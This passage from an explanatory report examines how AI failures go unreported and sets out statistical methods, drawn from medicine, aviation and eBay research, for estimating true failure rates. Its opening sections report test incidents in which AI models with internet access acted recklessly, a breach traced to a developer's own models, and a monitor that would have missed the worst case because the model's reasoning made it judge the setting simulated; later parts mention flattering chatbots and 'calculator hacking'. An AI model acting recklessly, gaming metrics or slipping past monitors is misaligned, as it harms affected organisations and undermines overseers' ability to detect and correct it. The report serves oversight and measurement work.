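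User complaints played no part, because the tests had no ordinary users and the organisations that Anthropic reached could not have complained about something they hadn't noticed. For the same reason, forgiveness didn't hide these incidents.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the company first reviewed about 141,000 test runs with an automated search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found three of the four incidents now known but missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate, and found the fourth incident among them. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

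Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar incidents would be. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitoring methods on the main incidents, the method would have missed the most worrying one, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated.

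Anthropic's view of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to operational mistakes than to a problem with the models' behaviour, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. That took almost two months, while California's deadline is 15 days. This supports Arnold and Llerena's case for a trigger that doesn't depend on what was going on inside the model.

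A cluster of disclosures may show when companies started looking for incidents more than when the incidents happened. Hugging Face noticed a break-in, OpenAI traced it to its own models and said so, and Anthropic then looked for similar cases. California did not require any of these announcements. If Hugging Face had missed the break-in, the incidents Anthropic found might still be unknown. *Mission Local* mentions that Meta has since publicised an incident of its own.

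### How much hospitals and doctors miss

Nobody has measured how many AI incidents go unreported, so the best comparison comes from medicine. Drug regulators rely on doctors and other health workers to report suspected side effects, and researchers can check how complete those reports are by searching for side effects more thoroughly.

Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had made this check. Each compared the number of reactions that people reported with the number found by more intensive methods, such as following patients closely or going through their records:

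share missing = 1 − (reactions reported ÷ reactions found)

The median estimate was that 94% of reactions were missing, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. When nearly all reactions are missing, a small error in the reporting rate produces a large error in the estimated total. For a regulator with 100 reports, the total would be about 560 reactions if 82% are missing, about 1,700 if 94% are missing, and 5,000 if 98% are missing.

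Serious reactions also went unreported. In studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. At those rates, family doctors would report 5% of all reactions but 20% of the more serious ones, so the serious ones' share of reports would be four times their true share. But in hospital studies, the median was 95% even for the more serious reactions. Each figure comes from only a handful of studies, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the figures suggest that a regulator can't assume it will hear about the worst cases and miss only the trivial ones.

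Classen and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, compared three methods of detecting adverse events on the same 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. In the Global Trigger Tool method, trained reviewers searched each record for triggers, which are signs that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. A doctor then determined whether the patient had been harmed.

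| Method | Harmful events found |
|---|---|
| Reviewing records for triggers | 354 |
| Automatic search of billing and discharge codes | 35 |
| Voluntary reports by hospital staff | 4 |

The record review found almost 90 times as many events as the voluntary reports. No reasonable change in the definition of harm would close that gap, although reviewers can disagree about what counts and some of the 354 events were mild and temporary. The hospitals' staff reported almost nothing even though they were trained, worked where the harm occurred and had a dedicated reporting system.

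Organisations that use AI should not treat a low number of voluntary reports as a sign of safety. They can apply the same method to AI, using chat logs in place of patient records. For a customer service chatbot, triggers might include a refund that staff had to issue by hand, an employee overruling the chatbot's answer, or a customer asking the same question again the next day. Reading only the conversations with a trigger takes far less time than reading all of them.

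The numbers themselves do not apply to AI incidents. The people who failed to report were mostly professionals, and their usual reasons, such as lack of time or doubt that the drug caused the harm, have little to do with forgiveness. Trained hospital staff also record how a patient is doing until discharge, whereas a chat log usually ends before the user has acted on the advice. Hospitals know how many patients they treated, but no one outside a developer knows how many conversations its chatbot had, so even a perfect count of AI incidents in the press would not give a rate.

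The comparison may be too favorable to AI companies, because users often don't realize that a confident answer was wrong, whereas a nurse who sees a patient collapse after an injection knows that something has happened.

### Protecting people who report

Aviation is the usual model for encouraging reports. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report dangerous situations to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA cannot punish them, and it removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports against the people who sent them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as there was no crime or accident and the pilot has no other recent violation.

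Protecting people who report incidents helps those who are afraid to report, but forgiveness creates a different problem. A customer who was given the wrong refund rule isn't afraid of being punished for reporting it. Protection would do more for an engineer at an AI company who sees a test go wrong, or for a pharmacy manager who worries that admitting the chatbot's mistake will lead to a lawsuit. SB 53 already has a separate channel for certain employees, whose reports are also exempt from public records requests.

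The aviation system's reports also come with a warning not to use them to work out how common a problem is. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is only a minimum for the number of incidents. Companies and regulators who copy the system for AI should include the same warning.

### Reports from third parties

People other than the user can report a failure even if the user has forgiven it. The most useful reports often come from people who deal with the consequences, such as airline staff, pharmacists and court clerks. If one of the airline employees who corrected Moffatt on 17 November had reported the chatbot that day, the airline could have known about the failure 83 days before its representative admitted it. An airline could ask its staff to log every customer who quotes a rule that doesn't exist.

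Outside researchers can look for failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, because they know what they are testing for. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass each report to all the companies it affects, since a flaw in one model may also exist in others. But finding a flaw shows only that it can happen, not how many users have encountered it.

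Official testers can also report incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own tests of a Claude model. Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, was another third party. It found the attack, while the organisations that Anthropic contacted had found nothing, so a system that relies on victims to detect attacks will work best for those with good security teams.

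Third parties also depend on the access they get. According to *Mission Local*, the researchers whom OpenAI let investigate the Hugging Face breach could examine only an 18-day period, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, well before that period. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR lets it interview employees and see records from outside the period of the incidents. Each investigation required the company's permission.

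### Duties to look, and routine log review

A duty to report incidents found by a developer's own monitoring doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it can backfire because the company that searches hardest finds the most incidents and looks the least safe. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, companies have a reason to do a worse assessment or none at all.

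The law should therefore require companies to search for incidents as well as report them. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Regulators could also ask for the size and method of each search. A report of "three incidents in 141,006 test runs" is far more informative than one of "three incidents", and a company that found nothing would have to explain how hard it looked.

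Routine log review is the only one of these remedies that can find large numbers of forgiven failures. The best way to review logs depends on how rare the failure is. If a chatbot gives wrong refund advice in one conversation in 100, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 10 cases, whether or not the customers minded. If a dangerous failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, the same sample has only a 1% chance of containing one, so finding it would take a targeted search of all conversations, like Anthropic's. A company needs both methods, because a search for known danger signs will miss thousands of polite conversations in which the chatbot was wrong.

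Log review also finds harm that the people involved are unlikely to report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes scams, surveillance and other misuse that the company's investigators identified. A scammer who gets good help from a chatbot has no reason to complain, and the victim may not know that an AI was involved.

Small failures don't need individual incident reports. A regulator that received 1,800 separate reports a month from the invented chatbot would learn little from most of them. It could instead require a quarterly summary with the number of conversations read, the number of failures of each kind, and the estimated number of users affected. An ordinary audit sample would supply these figures. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic and anonymised reporting for less urgent events. An unusually severe case would still need its own report within days.

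The weakness of such a summary is that the company reviews the conversations itself. It might define a failure narrowly, or use an AI judge that misses the same kinds of mistakes its chatbot makes. With the users' permission, an outside auditor could review a random sample of a few hundred of the same conversations and publish how often its judgments match the company's. The auditor should draw most of the sample from conversations in which the company found no failures, because any missed failures would be there.

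## Estimating the true failure rate from incomplete reports

An audit sample lets a developer estimate how often its chatbot fails without waiting for users to complain. In the invented example, the chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month and users report 27 failures. Suppose a reader checks 400 of those conversations, drawn at random, and finds a failure in 72:

failure rate = 72 ÷ 400 = 18%

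margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The 1.96 makes this a 95% confidence interval. Over the whole month, that is about 1,800 failures, give or take 380, so the 27 reports cover about 1.5% of them (between 1.2% and 1.9%). Users' forgiveness can't lower the failure estimate.

The sample also shows which kinds of failure are underrepresented in the reports. If 40 of the 72 sampled failures are blunt and 32 are flattering, then flattering failures make up 44% of the sample but only 2 of the 27 reports. Estimates for each kind are less certain than the overall estimate. The 32 flattering failures imply about 800 in the month, but the plausible range is 530 to 1,070. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many conversations.

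### Oversampling rare and severe failures

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 conversations contain dangerous medical advice. A random sample of 400 has a 44% chance of containing none of them. The team could instead search for the names of medicines, find 500 conversations that mention one, and read 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,500. Each failure then counts for the size of its group divided by the number read:

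medicine group: 6 failures × 500 ÷ 200 = 15

other conversations: 0 failures × 9,500 ÷ 200 = 0

Without this weighting, 6 failures in 400 conversations would give an estimate of 150 for the month, more than seven times the true number. But the weights also make the estimate unstable, since a single failure among the other conversations would add 47.5 to the total. Even if all 200 conversations sampled from that group are clean, the remaining 9,300 could still plausibly contain about 140 failures.

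*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer version that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, runs every day. An AI model gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to enter the sample. The score affects only which posts get checked, not whether they are judged to break the rules, and every post has some chance of selection. The team then corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each post's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. In three policy areas, sampling this way raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

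Sampling that favors high-risk posts too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the risk score made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

Dobi and colleagues also found that the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They note that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. A chatbot user who wants praise has a similar reason not to report it.

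### When the reader misses failures too

Readers may miss some of the failures in an audit sample. Suppose this reader catches 90% of blunt errors but only 30% of flattering ones, as in the earlier test with known errors. In the 400 conversations, the reader would find 36 of the 40 blunt failures and about 10 of the 32 flattering ones, so the failure rate would appear to be 11.5%. Dividing each count by its own catch rate gives 40 blunt failures and 33 flattering ones, which is close to the truth. Dividing both by the average catch rate of 60% would give a similar total, but with 60 blunt failures and 17 flattering ones.

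The correction is imprecise for flattering failures. If the team tested the reader on only 50 of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 17% to 43%. If the reader then found 10 flattering failures, the actual number could be between 23 and 59.

A team without a set of known errors can have two people read the same conversations separately. Suppose the first finds 60 failures, the second finds 54, and 45 are on both lists. The second reader caught 45 of the first reader's 60, or 75%. If the second reader catches 75% of all failures, there are 72 in total. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for cases where nobody recorded which defects both inspectors found, but points out that knowing the overlap should make the estimate more precise. Readers should therefore mark each failure they find, not just report a total. The estimate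 will still be too low if both readers overlook the same flattering failures.

### Weighting reports by how often users report

Audits take time, so a team may want to rely on ordinary reports between them. The audit suggests that users report 25 of about 1,000 blunt failures, or 2.5%, and 2 of about 800 flattering ones, or 0.25%. Each report of a blunt failure therefore stands for 40 failures, and each report of a flattering one stands for 400:

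25 ÷ 0.025 + 2 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,000 + 800 = 1,800

In the month of the audit, this calculation only reproduces the audit's figures. It becomes useful in later months, when the team has new reports but no new audit, though its estimates can then be wrong. Each additional report of a flattering failure adds 400 to the estimate. If users send an average of two such reports a month, about one month in seven will have none by chance, and the estimate for that month will fall to about 1,000. The calculation also misses any kind of failure that users never report, whatever weights the team uses.

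The more serious problem is that the weights are valid only if users' reporting habits haven't changed. In the earlier case where greater forgiveness cut reports from 27 to 18, the old weights would give an estimate of about 1,200 failures instead of 1,800.

Cities can estimate reporting rates without an audit. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) does this using duplicate reports of the same pothole or fallen tree. The first report tells the city that the problem exists, and the rate of further reports indicates how readily people in that area report problems. The method only works when several people can come across the same problem. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's wrong answer, so it would work only for shared failures such as outages.

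### Correcting an imperfect AI monitor

An AI monitor can label all 10,000 conversations, but some of its labels will be wrong. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it flags 70% of the real failures, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly passes 95% of the conversations without one. It flags 1,670 conversations, or 16.7%. This share combines real finds and false alarms:

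flagged = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, first published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

failure rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.167 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.117 ÷ 0.65 = 18%

The monitor caught 1,260 of the 1,800 failures and raised 410 false alarms. By chance, the false alarms nearly offset the 540 failures it missed, so its total was close to the true count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected AI judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. If the true failure rate fell by half, to 9%, this monitor would flag 10.9% of conversations, and the flagged rate would fall by only about a third.

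False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a failure, about 99% of the hypothetical monitor's flags would be wrong. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally publish the uncorrected figure, but they apply the formula once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of that figure. The monitor's 5% false alarm rate is well above a tenth of its uncorrected figure.

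The formula also works only if the monitor's error rates stay the same, and they may not. Suppose the 70% sensitivity is an average, because the monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 blunt failures but only 360 of the 800 flattering ones. If the developer then fixes every blunt failure, the true failure rate is 8%, but the monitor now catches only 45% of the remaining failures. It flags 8.2% of conversations, and the formula with the old sensitivity gives a failure rate of 4.9%. The developer would seem to have fixed about 300 flattering failures as well, although it fixed none.

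### Adding AI labels to a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the team to know the monitor's error rates. People read a random sample, the monitor labels both the sample and the unread conversations, and the team uses the monitor's labels to check whether the sample was unusual:

failure rate = share found by people + λ × (share flagged among unread − share flagged in sample)

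The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the monitor's weight in the estimate. Suppose a random sample of 400 conversations contains 80 failures, or 20%. The monitor flags 18.5% of the sample but only 16.7% of the unread conversations, which suggests the sample contained too many failures by chance. With λ = 1, the estimate falls from 20% to 18.2%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the monitor is biased. This is because the monitor makes the same errors, on average, inside and outside the sample. If λ is 0, the method is an ordinary audit.

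Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. Their formulas give these margins of error for the invented chatbot if people read 400 conversations and the monitor labels the other 9,600:

| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
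| Human labels alone | 3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates measured on the same 400 | 4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.66) | 2.8 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one that ignores the monitor, because dividing by 0.65 magnifies every uncertainty in the monitor's error rates. Without a monitor, people would have to read about 700 conversations to match the precision of the last row.

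Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because other methods can become biased if the labelled sample differs from the conversations the team wants to measure. Suppose the failure rate was 18% in October, when the team labelled its sample, and had risen to 25% by December. If the monitor's error rates haven't changed, Rogan-Gladen gives 25%, while prediction-powered inference with the October labels and λ = 1 gives 22.6%. But Rogan-Gladen also failed when the developer fixed only blunt failures, because that changed the monitor's error rates. A team that labels a fresh random sample each time avoids both problems and can use the more precise method.

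A monitor may help less with some failures than with others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that AI predictions can be good for most of the data but systematically wrong for the rest, and that inaccurate predictions can make the estimate worse. Here the monitor would probably add little to a separate estimate of flattering failures. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any leniency or blind spot among the people who read the sample carries over into the estimate.

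### Using the overlap between two lists

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then counting how many animals in a second catch have tags. If most of them do, the population is probably small. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), researchers also use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in software. The calculation with two readers was a small example of this method.

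The chatbot's developer has a list of 27 user reports and a list of 1,260 failures that the monitor flagged and people confirmed. If 23 failures are on both lists, then:

total failures = 27 × 1,260 ÷ 23 ≈ 1,479

This estimate is 321 failures too low. The monitor found 23 of the 27 reported failures, or 85%, and the formula is accurate only if the monitor also found 85% of the unreported ones. But the monitor found only 70% of all failures. The rates differ because obvious failures, such as code that crashes, tend to appear in both the user reports and the monitor's findings, while many failures that flatter the user appear in neither.

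Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with disease registers. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make a register look more complete than it is. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a formula that estimates a minimum, because the researchers expected milder cases of whooping cough to be missing. The figure of 1,479 is also best read as a minimum.

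The estimate could not be treated as a minimum if failures on one list were less likely to appear on the other. For example, a monitor that looks for users correcting the chatbot would mostly find failures that users had already fixed and so had little reason to report. The lists would then overlap too little, making the estimate too high.

Making a separate estimate for each kind of failure helps. Suppose the monitor found 22 of the 25 reported blunt failures and 1 of the 2 reported flattering ones:

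blunt: 25 × 900 ÷ 22 ≈ 1,023

flattering: 2 × 360 ÷ 1 = 720

The total of 1,743 is much closer to 1,800, but the second figure depends on a single shared report. If both reported failures had been on the monitor's list, the estimate would be 360, and if neither had, there would be no estimate.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because researchers need a third to assess how the other two depend on each other. An airline could add a list by having its staff log the wrong answers that customers quote to them. But *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) points out that nobody observes the cases that are on no list, so even with three lists, the estimate depends on an assumption about those cases.

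### Showing known failures to testers

A team can also measure the reporting rate by showing known failures to people who have agreed to test the product, then counting how many appear in the ordinary feedback record. The team should tell testers beforehand that some answers will be wrong, use only harmless errors, and correct them afterwards. Pinterest similarly tests its AI labeller on posts that experts have already classified before counting its results, but this checks the labeller rather than whether users would report the posts.

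Reporting is so rare that this takes a lot of testing. At the invented rates, 4,000 flattering failures would produce only about 10 reports. Testers may also report more than ordinary users do because they know someone is studying them. If testers reported 5% of failures, the team would estimate 540 failures from 27 reports by ordinary users, when there were actually 1,800.

The method is more practical for finding out where reports disappear. If the team asks testers to report all of 100 known failures and only 80 reports arrive, the reporting channel is losing a fifth of them. The team can also ask testers whether they noticed each error. The share who notice an error is much larger than the share who report it, so about 100 testers would be enough for a rough estimate.

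### Giving a range

When no assumption about the missing failures is credible, the team can still work out the lowest and highest rates that fit what it knows. From the 27 reports alone, assuming each is a real failure, the rate could be anywhere from 0.27% to 100%. Adding the monitor's confirmed finds raises the lower limit. The two lists together contain 27 + 1,260 − 23 = 1,264 different failures, so the rate for the month is at least 12.6%, however forgiving the users are.

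Ranges are also useful when people can't read part of an audit sample. Suppose 40 of the 400 users refuse permission and the reader finds 65 failures in the other 360 conversations. The failure rate in the sample is then between 16%, if none of the 40 unread conversations contains a failure, and 26%, if all of them do. A team that believes the unread conversations go wrong at least as often as the others can raise the lower end to 18%. The ordinary margin of error for a sample of 400 widens the range further.

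Even weak assumptions about the reporting rate can narrow the estimate enough to make it useful. If a team is confident that users report between 0.5% and 5% of failures, 27 reports imply between 540 and 5,400 failures. That range is too wide to show whether this month was better than last month, but it does show that the true number is far higher than 27.

### Silence as information on eBay

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2008) tried to learn from missing feedback on eBay, where buyers and sellers could then rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. According to the paper's 2006 working version, buyers left no rating in 32% of 51,062 rare coin auctions, and about 99% of the ratings they did leave were positive.

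Dellarocas and Wood assumed that people either rated honestly or said nothing. They estimated the satisfaction and reporting rates that best explained how often each combination of buyer and seller behavior occurred, such as a positive rating from the buyer and silence from the seller. Their most detailed model, which also used the timing of ratings, estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied.

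A simpler version of the model shows why silence was informative:

| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Share of these who left a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41.1% |

These figures imply that about 55% of silent buyers were dissatisfied, compared with 18.5% of all buyers. Satisfied buyers usually left a rating, so a missing rating suggested dissatisfaction. Nearly all users of the hypothetical chatbot are silent, and 17.8% of their conversations contain a failure, almost the same as the 18% for all conversations. A chatbot's developer can therefore learn very little from any one user's silence.

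The mildly dissatisfied buyers are the closest parallel to forgiving chatbot users, although the study can't show whether they forgave anything. Dellarocas and Wood write that sellers seemed willing to "forgive" buyers who paid late or not at all in exchange for a positive rating. But they observed only that sellers who had received a positive rating were less likely to post a complaint, and some of those sellers may still have resented the buyer.

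The method would be hard to apply to chatbots because it needs two parties who rate each other, and a chatbot doesn't rate its users. Dellarocas and Wood also prove that without extra assumptions, such as honest rating, nobody can recover the true rates from the pattern of ratings and silences.

*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) used a simpler measure for eBay sellers, dividing their positive ratings by all their transactions, including unrated ones. For example, if two sellers each have 100 sales and one negative rating, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 50, they score 80% and 50%. If only rated sales counted, they would score 98.8% and 98.0%. An experiment showed that the missing ratings contained information about quality. When eBay moved sellers with higher scores up in some buyers' search results, those buyers were more likely to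 buy on the site again.

A chatbot developer could calculate positive ratings per conversation in the same way. The result might help the developer compare versions of a product, but it would not be a failure rate, and a version that flattered users more could easily score higher.

### Comparing two releases when forgiveness may have changed

A new release can change how users react as well as how often the model fails. If it has a warmer tone, reports may fall because users have become more forgiving. The team therefore needs a comparison that doesn't depend on users' reactions, and a separate check on whether those reactions have changed:

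1. Write down what counts as a failure, and keep the readers' instructions and the version of the AI judge fixed.
2. Before launch, take random past conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have both models write the next response.
3. Have people check both responses without knowing which model wrote which.
4. At launch, assign users at random to the old or new release for the same few weeks, and audit a random sample from each. Hide the user's reaction until the reader has given a verdict.
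5. Measure the AI judge's errors separately for each release.
6. Divide each release's reports by its estimated number of failures to see whether the reporting rate has changed.

Giving both releases the same requests makes the comparison in the third step more precise. Suppose the old release fails on 72 of 400 requests, the new one fails on 48, and 32 requests are failed by both. The improvement is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. If each release had been given different requests, the margin would be 4.9 points.

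OpenAI has tested this kind of replay on its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. The researchers had each candidate model continue real conversations from an earlier release, used an AI grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and counted again after launch. When disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

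The replay was much less useful for small changes. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour called calculator hacking, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. The same AI grader produced the predictions and the results, so a failure it can't recognise would be missing from both. Replaying a single response also can't show how users would react to the new release, so the team still needs the audit at launch.

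The fifth step matters because a judge may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology exam questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

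Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each model. A J of 1 means the judge is perfect, and a J of 0 means its verdicts carry no information. The invented monitor has a J of 0.65. In the biology test, the judge's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, so a team that saw this gap would have had reason not to trust the comparison. The comparison can also mislead when the gap is small. On maths questions, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

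The sixth step deals with the worst case in the original example, in which failures rise from 1,800 to 2,700 while forgiveness rises to 60%, and the developer still receives 27 reports. Audits of 400 conversations from each release would find about 72 failures in the old release and 108 in the new one, an increase of 9 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.8. The reporting rate would have fallen from 1.5% to 1%. The team would then know that the new release was worse and that users were reporting a smaller share of failures, but it would have to ask users whether forgiveness was the reason.

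Detecting smaller changes requires reading many more conversations. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 15%, people would have to read about 2,400 conversations from each release. If each release had 10,000 conversations and the monitor labelled all of them, prediction-powered inference would reduce the number people have to read to about 1,500 per release. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for such calculations.

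| Method | Data it needs | Main assumption | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | Random conversations and people to read them | Readers recognise failures | Misses rare failures and those that readers overlook |
| Oversampling | A sign of risk and each conversation's chance of selection | Every conversation has some chance of selection | One find in a low-risk group swings the total |
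| Weighting by reporting rate | Current reports and an earlier audit | Users still report at the same rates | Mistakes greater forgiveness for fewer failures |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | AI labels and the monitor's error rates | The error rates haven't changed | Goes wrong when the mix of failures changes |
| Prediction-powered inference | AI labels for all conversations and human labels for a random sample | The sample represents the rest and the human labels are right | Gains little from a poor monitor; old labels bias it |
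| Capture-recapture | Two or more lists of confirmed failures | Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on another | Too low when obvious failures reach both lists |
| Known failures shown to testers | Testers who consent and the ordinary feedback channel | Testers report as other users do | Testers report more, so the estimate of failures is too low |
| Bounds | Confirmed failures and the number of unchecked cases | Few or none | The range is too wide to guide a decision |
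| Counting silence | Ratings and the total number of transactions | Satisfied people usually leave a rating | Nearly everyone is silent |
| Replaying past requests | Past conversations and access to both models | New users will ask for similar things | Misses failures that depend on tools or later messages |
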